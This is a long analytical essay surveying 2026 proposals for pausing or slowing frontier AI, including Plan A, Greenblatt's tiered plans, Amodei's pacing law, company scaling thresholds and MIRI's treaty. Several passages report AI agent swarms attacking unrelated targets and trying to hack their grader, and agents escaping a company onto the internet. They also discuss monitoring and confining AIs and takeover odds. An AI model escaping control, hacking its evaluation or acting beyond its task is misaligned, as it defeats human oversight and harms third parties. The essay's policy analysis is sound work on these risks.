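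The researcher Tom Davidson favours limiting computing power for a different reason. Plan A lets the world build far more chips but restricts their use, and Davidson compares these chips to dry tinder. If the deal broke down, companies could use all of them at once. The group's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing power. If the same ratio holds in reverse, ten times the computing power would shorten a one-year explosion to two months. A failed Plan A could therefore leave the world worse off than no deal.

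The plan addresses this by making the build-up reversible: rival countries would be able to destroy the new chips if the deal failed. By then, though, destroying them would wreck everyone's economy, so governments might not do it. Kokotajlo concedes this, but thinks they would hold back only if the danger seemed fairly small. The safeguard therefore again depends on governments judging the danger correctly.

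He calls Davidson's alternative "very reasonable" but still prefers his own version. People can't undo the discovery of an algorithm the way they can destroy chips. Extra computing power also makes it possible to use safer, less efficient methods. And he suspects that new kinds of AI cause more misalignment than more copies of the existing kind. The choice seems to depend on how likely the deal is to fail. If the chance is anywhere near 50%, Davidson's worry deserves a lot of weight.

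### Would any government do it?

The authors' estimates of the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, range from 5% to 20%. The plan needs a deal with China, a serious slowdown of AI companies and total transparency, and Kokotajlo doesn't expect any of these to happen.

He replies to people who call the plan unrealistic that governments can change their minds very quickly. The Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of a Claude model, out of concern that users could bypass its safeguards. In the war games, leaders quite often agree to shut everything down, though usually after a dangerous AI has escaped. A detailed plan might help them act earlier.

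China may be harder to persuade than the scenario suggests. Mowshowitz cites critics who think China would accept equality with America in AI but would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent. The scenario does lock in some American advantage in computing power. If America also refuses to give up its lead, there may be no terms that both would accept. Kokotajlo treats the exact balance of computing power as negotiable.

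### Minds held in place

The halt would keep a vast number of AIs, each as capable as a top human expert, at a fixed level for years. Mitchell Porter, a commenter on Mowshowitz's survey, argues that this couldn't be done, because a million digital copies of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann would not stay within any political order, however well regulated. Porter thinks superintelligence would follow within a few years. The commenter who explained the team's modelling asked who would build it, since legal research would be closely monitored and an illegal project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. This is a good answer if the monitoring works, but Porter claims that it wouldn't work against so many minds of this quality.

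Even if the monitoring works, confining these AIs and putting them to work for human purposes could be a moral wrong on an enormous scale if they have interests that matter. The scenario includes some protections for AIs, but they serve largely to make the AIs cooperate.

A defender of the plan could say that the halt takes nothing away from existing AIs, since it only prevents people from building more capable ones. Racing ahead would also create huge numbers of AIs, with less time to find out whether they can suffer. But the plan would still confine AIs and force them to work, and the only ways to avoid that are to give them more freedom or not to build them.

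### The authors' odds

Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Given a 5–20% chance of adoption, there is a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe.

The 15% looks low next to the 50% chance that the deal fails or badly degrades. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on humanity under today's racing conditions. If a collapsed deal brought those conditions back, collapse alone would contribute a risk of more than 25%. The numbers are compatible only if a badly degraded deal would often still work, or if the years of research before a collapse would make the later race much safer.

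Kokotajlo believes that alignment is probably solvable with enough time if governments carry out Plan A really well, but overall he expects that "we are not going to solve these problems in time."

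## Short slowdowns triggered when AI takes over AI research

Plan A needs a deal with China that its authors think is unlikely. A shorter slowdown requires much less agreement, because a company or country can slow down by using up its lead over competitors, as in the "surgical pause" debated in 2023. Supporters would start the slowdown when AI begins to build its successors, since AIs can then help with alignment and progress may soon become too fast for people to follow.

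A country that slows down alone may also lose its lead less quickly than it fears. The AI Futures Project points out that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

### Greenblatt's plans for different amounts of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) matches a strategy to each level of action that the people in charge might be willing to take. Its Plan A is separate from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, though both last about ten years.

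| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety, with slow and controlled AI progress |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Alignment work, then a quick and perhaps makeshift handoff to AIs |
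| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Getting what safety research it can from AIs, with little computing power, and preparing a handoff that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Building political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A and 75% under his Plan E. Delay doesn't account for all of the difference, since leaders who would accept a ten-year slowdown would probably also spend more on safety and take more care. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a 15% risk of total catastrophe under the AI Futures Project's ten-year plan, so even people who agree on the length of a slowdown can differ by a factor of two on how much risk would remain.

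Greenblatt weighs how likely each situation is against how dangerous it would be, and concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. These plans depend mainly on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

### Where Greenblatt's Plan C would pause

Greenblatt later helped draft a roadmap for a company in the position that Plan C describes. According to the summary *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the drafters assume that a responsible company is in the lead and will accept a slowdown of several months, and that a rival would overtake it within 1 to 12 months.

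The company pauses once it has AIs that could take over managing AI development if they were also aligned. At a minimum, such AIs could automate both AI research and continuing safety research. The drafters expect AIs to become both dangerous and very useful for safety work before then, at around the point where they triple the effective labour going into AI research. The company continues past this point while monitoring and confining its AIs.

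At that point the company stops making its AIs more capable in general. It spends the pause making them trustworthy and better at safety work, then hands over to them nearly all the work of building their successors, along with the strategic decisions. The pause should use most of the lead but not all of it, because the AIs in charge will also need some time to proceed carefully.

As with other late pauses, the argument for waiting this long is that more capable AIs are more useful for safety research. This assumes that the risk of catastrophe before this level is fairly low. According to the summary, the drafters don't state that assumption, and their explanation is "pretty fuzzy".

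They do allow pausing at other levels. If the company might lose control of its AIs before reaching the planned level, it could stop at the most capable AIs it can still control, although the drafters would usually accept some of this risk to save more time for later. A company with a large lead can stop earlier. If China is advancing mostly by stealing American work, American companies could slow to the pace China would manage without the thefts and lose almost nothing.

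The company might also continue past the planned level if smarter AIs would get the safety research done faster. The drafters doubt that they would, because people have to understand the research well enough to know that it is correct, and smarter AIs would have to wait for them.

Greenblatt's Plan C is still unsafe. The drafters think a takeover by misaligned AIs is arguably its most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to do worse. They think companies will probably go past the right stopping point and keep humans nominally in charge until the humans can no longer follow what is happening.

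A pause of a few months could still lead to a longer one. The company could use its AIs to invent ways for countries to check on each other's AI projects, or to show governments how dangerous the technology has become. That might persuade a government to adopt something like Greenblatt's Plan B, or even Plan A. The company could also stop, let its rivals overtake it and give them its safety research. This would be a convincing warning because the company would be giving up its lead, but the drafters doubt that any chief executive would agree to it.

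### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two developments had convinced him to call for a slowdown.

AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei feared that this loop could move too fast for people to understand and control the results. He was also concerned about an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

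He proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. In the first, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals do. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

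Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability and they used it to advance alignment.

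Anthropic could not provide a slowdown of a year or two alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A company acting alone is therefore in the position of Greenblatt's Plan C, while Amodei is asking for roughly the time in Plan B. Getting that much time would require the US government to hold back all the American companies, and perhaps also to slow China or reach an agreement with it. Amodei favours both talks with China and tighter controls on chip exports to it.

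A short slowdown may also not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the AI Futures Project does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AIs speeding up the work. On that view, the risk becomes very small only after many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international deal. Neither side has a measurement of how much alignment research remains. An extra year could prevent some disasters without solving the whole problem, so Amodei could be right about the benefit even if Lifland is right that a large risk would remain.

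### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Instead, he proposes an American law with five elements:

1. Risk assessments. Companies would assess the risks every time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
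2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators. Companies would have to give outside evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic has promised.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could make the wait much longer.
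5. Pacing the frontier. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practices and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

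The speed limit is the most direct response to AI taking over AI research. Companies have for years used AI for routine parts of the work, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, an AI might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should allow. Regulators would find it hard to draw a line between these by listing forbidden tasks. A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty because it restricts the newest model for a fixed time, whatever research the company planned to use it for, though someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

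Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and its safety researchers can use the new model during that time. Even the longer waits in the proposed law would not by themselves add a year or two, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Häggström calculates that if Anthropic were six Claude generations away from being unable to stop its AI, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Häggström also objects that Anthropic will adopt the 60-to-90-day wait only if its competitors do, and argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei could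 answer that a company that stops alone loses its influence over the rest of the industry. That answer holds only if the influence is worth more than the lost delay, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. Either one model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so one that comes only from more staff or chips doesn't count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

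Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold, and on 10 November 2026 it announced that it had, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. It based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

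The finding doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to respond by recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and regular risk reports that outsiders review. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that one part of the plan was already in place, an automated system for finding ways around Anthropic's own safeguards, which the company finished in October. Anthropic's goal was to make the system at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounties combined.

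This is much weaker than Anthropic's original 2023 policy, in which the company promised to pause training whenever its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Its current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

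OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a later trigger and a stronger response. Its "Critical" level for self-improvement required AI that could fully automate AI research. One sign would be that, for several months, each generation of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the company would decide when the halt began and ended. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for AI that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. It tied these levels mainly to tighter security.

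Waiting for a fivefold speed-up before beginning a halt is dangerously late, because confirming the speed-up would take several months, and AI would advance more in that time than in a year at the old pace. Anthropic's threshold is much earlier but triggers a much weaker response.

### A treaty that takes effect later

Governments could write a trigger into a treaty. In November 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which countries including the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. A fuller version from 2025 would give an international network of government AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. The trigger is a judgement about loss of control, and the automation of AI research would be only one reason for that judgement.

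Even a government that doubts the danger has little to lose by signing the treaty, since it expects the halt never to begin. But it would raise those doubts again when the institutes had to make the judgement. By then, a country close to automating AI research would also have more to gain by disputing the evidence. The treaty would help most if governments agreed in advance on what to measure and set up inspections before they needed them.

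### Seeing the threshold in time

Anthropic's experience suggests that even a company with all the data can have trouble telling whether it has crossed a threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted copy, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Reasonable changes to the method could easily move a figure of 1.97 to either side of 2.

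Nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused its speed-up in 2025, although it thought AI had since become a key reason the faster trend continued. Someone who attributed more of the progress to AI could reach a different conclusion from the same data.

The evidence also arrives late. Benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is finished, and Anthropic has acknowledged that in the past it recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. If AI took 18 months to go from fully automating coding to top-expert level, as in the AI Futures Project's example, a company that spent six months confirming the speed-up before slowing down would have used a third of that period.

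Acting on forecasts, as Anthropic did in November, avoids the lag but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

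A sudden jump in capabilities would be even worse. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Google's April 2025 safety plan assumes that progress will be fairly predictable, without unexpectedly large jumps, and that there will be enough time to work out protections after dangerous capabilities appear. It also depends on someone correctly judging which level is dangerous. Any plan that waits for a trigger relies on similar assumptions.

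The stopping point in Greenblatt's Plan C would be harder to recognise than a doubling. People struggle to check whether conceptual alignment research is right. If AIs are much worse at such research than at making models more capable, AI research might already have accelerated enormously by the time they were good enough to take it over. A company could not identify the right moment from the speed-up alone.

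### Whether a company wants to find the threshold crossed

If crossing a threshold means stopping, a company has a strong reason to find that it is still below it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares while Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should police itself. The temptation would be strongest at the leading company, where the threshold also matters most.

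Companies also have reasons to announce that they have crossed the threshold. Investors may like to hear that a company's AI is speeding up its own research, and a warning can prompt regulators to act against rivals too. When Anthropic called for a pause earlier in 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train".

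Anthropic's November finding is consistent with either motive, or with honest reporting. It is at least evidence that a company will sometimes declare that its own threshold has been crossed. But the declaration didn't require Anthropic to stop anything, so it is weak evidence about what the company would do if the same finding meant shutting down its main research programme.

Outside evaluators reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about Anthropic, but not much of the evidence behind them. A regulator with the legal right to see everything would be in a stronger position.

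Even a regulator would face disputes that the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle. Lifland still wants governments to have the power to block dangerous training, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own activities. But the AI Futures Project sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap can begin on a set date, without anyone first having to prove that AI has taken over the research.

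## The case for stopping before AI reaches human level

A slowdown that begins when AI takes over AI research works only if people recognise in time that this is happening and then stop. Some people who fear superintelligence think this is too much to count on. They want to halt frontier development as soon as governments can arrange it, even though the AIs available during the halt would be less useful for alignment research.

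### Grace's answers to "not yet"

In *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026), Katja Grace responds to a view she often hears, that AI development should be paused, but not yet. She addresses four reasons people give for waiting and claims only that the opposing points are at least as likely to be true.

The main reason to wait is that pausing at the last possible moment would give safety researchers the most advanced AI to work with. Grace replies that nobody can stop at a precise moment, because stopping takes time and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. If a halt took a year to arrange and AI were progressing at twice its old rate, as METR estimates for Anthropic, AI would pass the intended stopping point by two years of progress at the old rate.

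How long it takes to stop AI development depends on who has to stop. The Trump administration ordered a halt to deployment of a Claude model very quickly, and it could probably order a few large American companies to stop development almost as fast, leaving the details for later. An international halt would take much longer, because the first round of negotiations might fail and governments often agree to measures that take effect a couple of years later. This argument therefore weighs most heavily against plans to wait and then halt development worldwide.

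A second reason to wait is that the willingness to pause may be limited, so that a few months used now would not be available later. Grace thinks a first pause would make another more likely, because a major obstacle today is the belief that pausing is impossible. A first pause would also establish the means to pause again, and it is better to try this for the first time before the stakes are highest.

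A company or country that stops alone, though, can pause only for about as long as its lead lasts, and any months of lead it uses now won't be available later. An international halt doesn't use up anyone's lead, so Grace's answer is much stronger in that case.

Other people fear a backlash. If development stops and no disaster follows, the public may conclude that the warnings were false. Grace thinks the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, and that people would become more active if they saw institutions controlling a technology. There is little evidence for either view. Covid lockdowns are a discouraging precedent because many people came to resent them, but a halt to frontier training would barely affect most people's daily lives. The greater danger is probably a badly designed pause that lets China catch up while the immediate risk is still low. One critic estimated about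 a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

The last reason is that today's models aren't dangerous. Grace answers that some already seem somewhat dangerous, nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and by the time people are confident, it will be very late to begin. The summer's incidents support the claim that nobody can tell. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay for the first anniversary of the book of that name, recounts that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose inside the company in May and soon reached the internet. OpenAI gave a partial account only at the end of July, after agents had hacked other companies, and in August the public learned that matters were much worse than the company's first announcements had implied. This is weak evidence that current models could cause a global catastrophe, but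 better evidence that outsiders may learn of a serious problem months after it starts.

If AI were advancing slowly, a year spent slowing it down would matter little, and researchers could study each model properly before the next one arrived. Grace's points about precedent and public confidence would apply however fast AI was advancing.

### Would a later halt be harder?

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, agrees with Grace and adds an argument about feasibility. He expects stopping to be harder once AI reaches human level, whereas people who want to wait tend to assume it will still be possible then. He counts an AI as human-level if it can do most jobs as well as skilled humans, a lower bar than matching the top experts in every field.

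His first reason is that human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would be strongly tempted to continue, and their lobbyists would fight any halt. These pressures would exist however fast AI reached human level. A commenter on the essay asked how stock market listings would affect the difficulty of pausing.

But a halt at human level would still let companies sell human-level AI, so they would lose only the profits from something better. A halt just short of that level would deny them the product their investors have been paying for. They might fight the earlier halt just as hard, though with less money. Dickens himself raises another counterargument, that if AI starts taking people's jobs, the public may turn against it so strongly that pausing becomes easier. He hopes this is right but doesn't want to rely on it.

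An AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and probably by more. Progress in capabilities is easy to measure, and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results. Recent models have improved more at mathematics and coding than at writing or philosophy. If one person in a garage with the latest model could do work that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would find it much harder to catch hidden projects.

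This would be a problem even if progress were slow, but its size depends on how much computing power AI research needs. The person in the garage might have excellent ideas but no way to test them. As long as important experiments need thousands of specialised chips, governments can look for those chips. If AIs discover much more efficient methods, Dickens's worry becomes serious.

Dickens's third reason applies to a company that plans to build a lead and use it for safety work at the end. Each time the company considers stopping, it must weigh a certain loss of profit against an uncertain chance of a catastrophe that a rival may cause anyway. Dickens can't imagine a company assessing the risk rationally under that pressure. Companies already face this choice, and would at any pace of progress, but they lose more by stopping as the technology becomes more valuable. The argument is much weaker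 against a halt that binds everyone.

Finally, machines that are cheaper and faster than workers, and that companies can copy without limit, could change society so much that a plan made today might no longer fit when governments had to carry it out. This reason depends more than the other three on how fast businesses adopt human-level AI. If adoption took decades, governments could revise their plans as they went. Upheaval could also help, since governments sometimes accept measures in a crisis that they had refused to consider before.

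Dickens makes a good case that opponents of a halt will be richer and that secret research may be easier. He can't show that these effects outweigh greater public fear, and nobody has measured any of them.

In a footnote, he concedes that by the time governments have the political support and the policies to pause, "as soon as possible" may already mean "at human level". This matters more now than it did in July because forecasts of human-level AI have since moved earlier. If an international halt took two years to negotiate, people who want one immediately and people who want one at human level could get it at about the same point, so both groups should want governments to start preparing now.

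The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long favoured this kind of preparation. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends first building the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, which it calls an Off Switch. An internationally coordinated halt would follow later.

### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a detailed plan for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop the advance of general AI capabilities, possibly for decades, and put pressure on countries that refused to join. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of halt Plan S.

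The halt has to be global because, the team estimates, a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States stopped alone. If only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The limits on training depend on how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
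- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum under MIRI's proposed treaty. The treaty would therefore stop companies from training new models on the scale of some that were already public when MIRI proposed it. People could still use existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, by contrast, companies would keep improving general AI until it matched top experts.

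Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research. Nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one, so they would rather set the limit too strict than too loose. Stopping later would also give chips more time to spread and governments more time to build secret data centres.

Their most distinctive argument is that a treaty limiting training can prevent a dangerous model from being built but does nothing about one that is already running. An AI that could do much of AI research might also find more efficient algorithms, which would let its owners make up for a shortage of chips. Governments would then have to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more intrusive.

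By this reasoning, the 2025 draft may already be out of date. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI now contributes a great deal to AI research. If so, a treaty signed today might need some of the controls on how AI is used that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid. They warned that their proposal could become less effective if governments delayed.

### Why it restricts research too

Limits on computing power gradually lose their effect if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval or monitoring. After ten years, training it would take about 1/59,000 of today's computation, and inspectors might have to worry about ordinary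 computers.

Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals nearly two years of average progress. An approach unlike today's neural networks might need far less computation still, and it might arrive with little warning.

For these reasons, the treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they aren't happy to propose it. They want the ban to be as narrow as possible, and they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work it covers.

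Plan A does almost the opposite and would require companies to publish their AI research. The plans differ because they have to last for different lengths of time. Publishing algorithms might be tolerable for ten years if governments controlled the large data centres, but over several decades, with efficiency tripling each year, it would defeat the purpose of stopping AI development.

### MIRI's doubts about using AI to solve alignment

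The treaty has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might not be enough, and leaders can always end a long halt early. Conditions for lifting the halt might include an alignment field with years of proven success, expert agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues also want time to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power, which would remain problems even if alignment proved easy.

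People who hope to use AI for alignment research would question why all this should take decades. Scher and colleagues call relying on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble", though they think it might work if companies had a real plan and were much more cautious than they are today.

The team gives two reasons for stopping before AI reaches human level. First, the earliest AIs able to do alignment research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be better at it but also more dangerous if misaligned. Second, people would need either AIs that were already aligned and trying to help, or a way to get useful work from AIs that weren't. The team thinks each is unlikely, and that it would be hard to know whether either had been achieved.

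Nate Soares of MIRI goes further in a comment included in Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of reactions to Plan A. Soares expects humans and AIs working together to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts that people would listen to it. Even so, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. If governments tried it, the results might frighten them into a full halt.

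Supporters of Plan A and MIRI both want the United States and China to control the world's AI chips together and stop the race, but they disagree about what to do after that. Plan A's supporters want to go on to develop more capable AI, under control, because they expect it to produce valuable research. MIRI thinks an AI able to do the hardest parts of that research would already be too dangerous to trust.

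The treaty would also hold back alignment research. Researchers would have to work with older models, and a ban on some machine learning research would probably also cover some safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo's objections to a lower ceiling apply more strongly here. Without better AI to help, the halt might need to be very long, and a secret project could slowly overtake the projects that had stopped.

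### What a later pause might be worth

People who want to wait can accept nearly everything Grace and Dickens say about the difficulty of stopping and still argue for aiming at a later pause, because it would be worth so much more. One of them guessed that an international pause would plausibly be ten times as beneficial once AI could significantly help with the problems the pause was meant to solve. That person thought pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful, because the models were too weak to help much.

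An early pause might also end before the dangerous period begins. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in March 2023 would have ended that autumn, years before AI began to automate AI research. It would have delayed the dangerous period by a few months, and people might then have had less patience for another pause.

This is a strong argument against a short pause now, but a weaker one against MIRI's treaty, which is meant to last until certain conditions are met. A treaty without an end date can collapse, though, and AI Futures' modelling gives even a ten-year deal only about a 50% chance of surviving largely intact. A halt that began well below human level and collapsed after ten years might leave the world with more chips, a similar alignment problem and another race.

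Those who favour stopping early also dispute the tenfold figure. AI may help least with philosophy and long-term strategy, where help matters most, because it learns best from large amounts of data and quick feedback, which these fields have little of. It might even slow them down by producing persuasive bad arguments or telling people that their bad ideas are good. If so, researchers could use an early pause to make AIs better at this kind of thinking, which would make a later pause more useful.

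The world could pause more than once, so the case for an early pause depends largely on how it would affect the chance of a later one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an early pause is worth 1 and a late one 10, and that without an early pause there is a 20% chance of getting a late one. Waiting is then worth 2 on average. If an early pause raised the chance of a late one to 30%, as Grace's argument about precedent suggests it might, pausing early would be worth 4. If it caused a backlash and cut the chance to 5%, it would be worth only 1.5. Even someone who believes the tenfold figure might therefore want to pause now. With these numbers, pausing early is better unless it cuts the chance of a late pause to below 10%. There is hardly any evidence about how a first pause would change the chance of a second.

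### Slowing down instead of stopping

Another view is that governments should begin now but slow AI development instead of halting it. One version would spread as much progress as AI made in 2025 over five to ten years. Nobody would have to identify the last safe moment, and the slowdown would need no agreed end before superintelligence. Researchers could deal with alignment problems as they appeared in gradually improving models. Under a halt, they might get stuck because they needed better models to make much more progress.

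Häggström thinks AI development should stop, not just slow down. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can barely see. He described Dario Amodei's September proposal as slowing to about 50 km/h when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. After reading Amodei's second essay, with its 14-day waiting period, he decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure.

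The comparison is persuasive if researchers can't see the edge. But a slower car needs less distance to stop, so slowing down helps a driver who can see a little way ahead. Supporters of a slowdown think that tests and minor incidents give them some warning, while Häggström evidently doesn't trust such warnings. Driving closer to the canyon also gains the driver nothing, so the metaphor leaves out the main benefit that people hope to get from waiting, which is that more capable AIs might help to find the edge.

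Häggström supports SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which asks companies to stop without waiting for anyone else. Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes making SURA the main demand. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He thinks, though, that the practical differences between the camps are smaller than they look.

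The usual reply to the argument for a slowdown is that governments can lift a pause that starts too early and proceed slowly if alignment research gets stuck without better models. They can't undo a catastrophe if they slow down too little. A halt is also simpler to define and enforce than a precise speed, and under a slowdown somebody still has to judge whether each further step is safe. Governments could also combine the two approaches by allowing one limited advance at a time, then halting until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the newest models.

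*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how one company could make its pause easy to reverse. The company would stop capabilities research on its own terms and move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

Some doubt that a pause would be easy to end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on continued investment, and that a halt would scare off investors who would be hard to win back. AI would then advance only as fast as chips improved. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and would therefore see an irreversible pause as a disaster. Others fear that a regulator created to prevent an AI accident would never have a reason to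 let AI advance, and cite nuclear power as a precedent.

Lost investment would probably delay a restart rather than prevent one, since human-level AI would still be enormously valuable and chips would keep getting cheaper. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would welcome a few extra years. The regulator is a more lasting obstacle, but it could be just as much of an obstacle under a slowdown that required companies to get permission for every advance. Still, the argument shows that an early pause could set AI development back by more than its planned length, particularly in a country that could not restart its industry as quickly as its rivals.

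## The case against slowing, and whether the leading country can afford it

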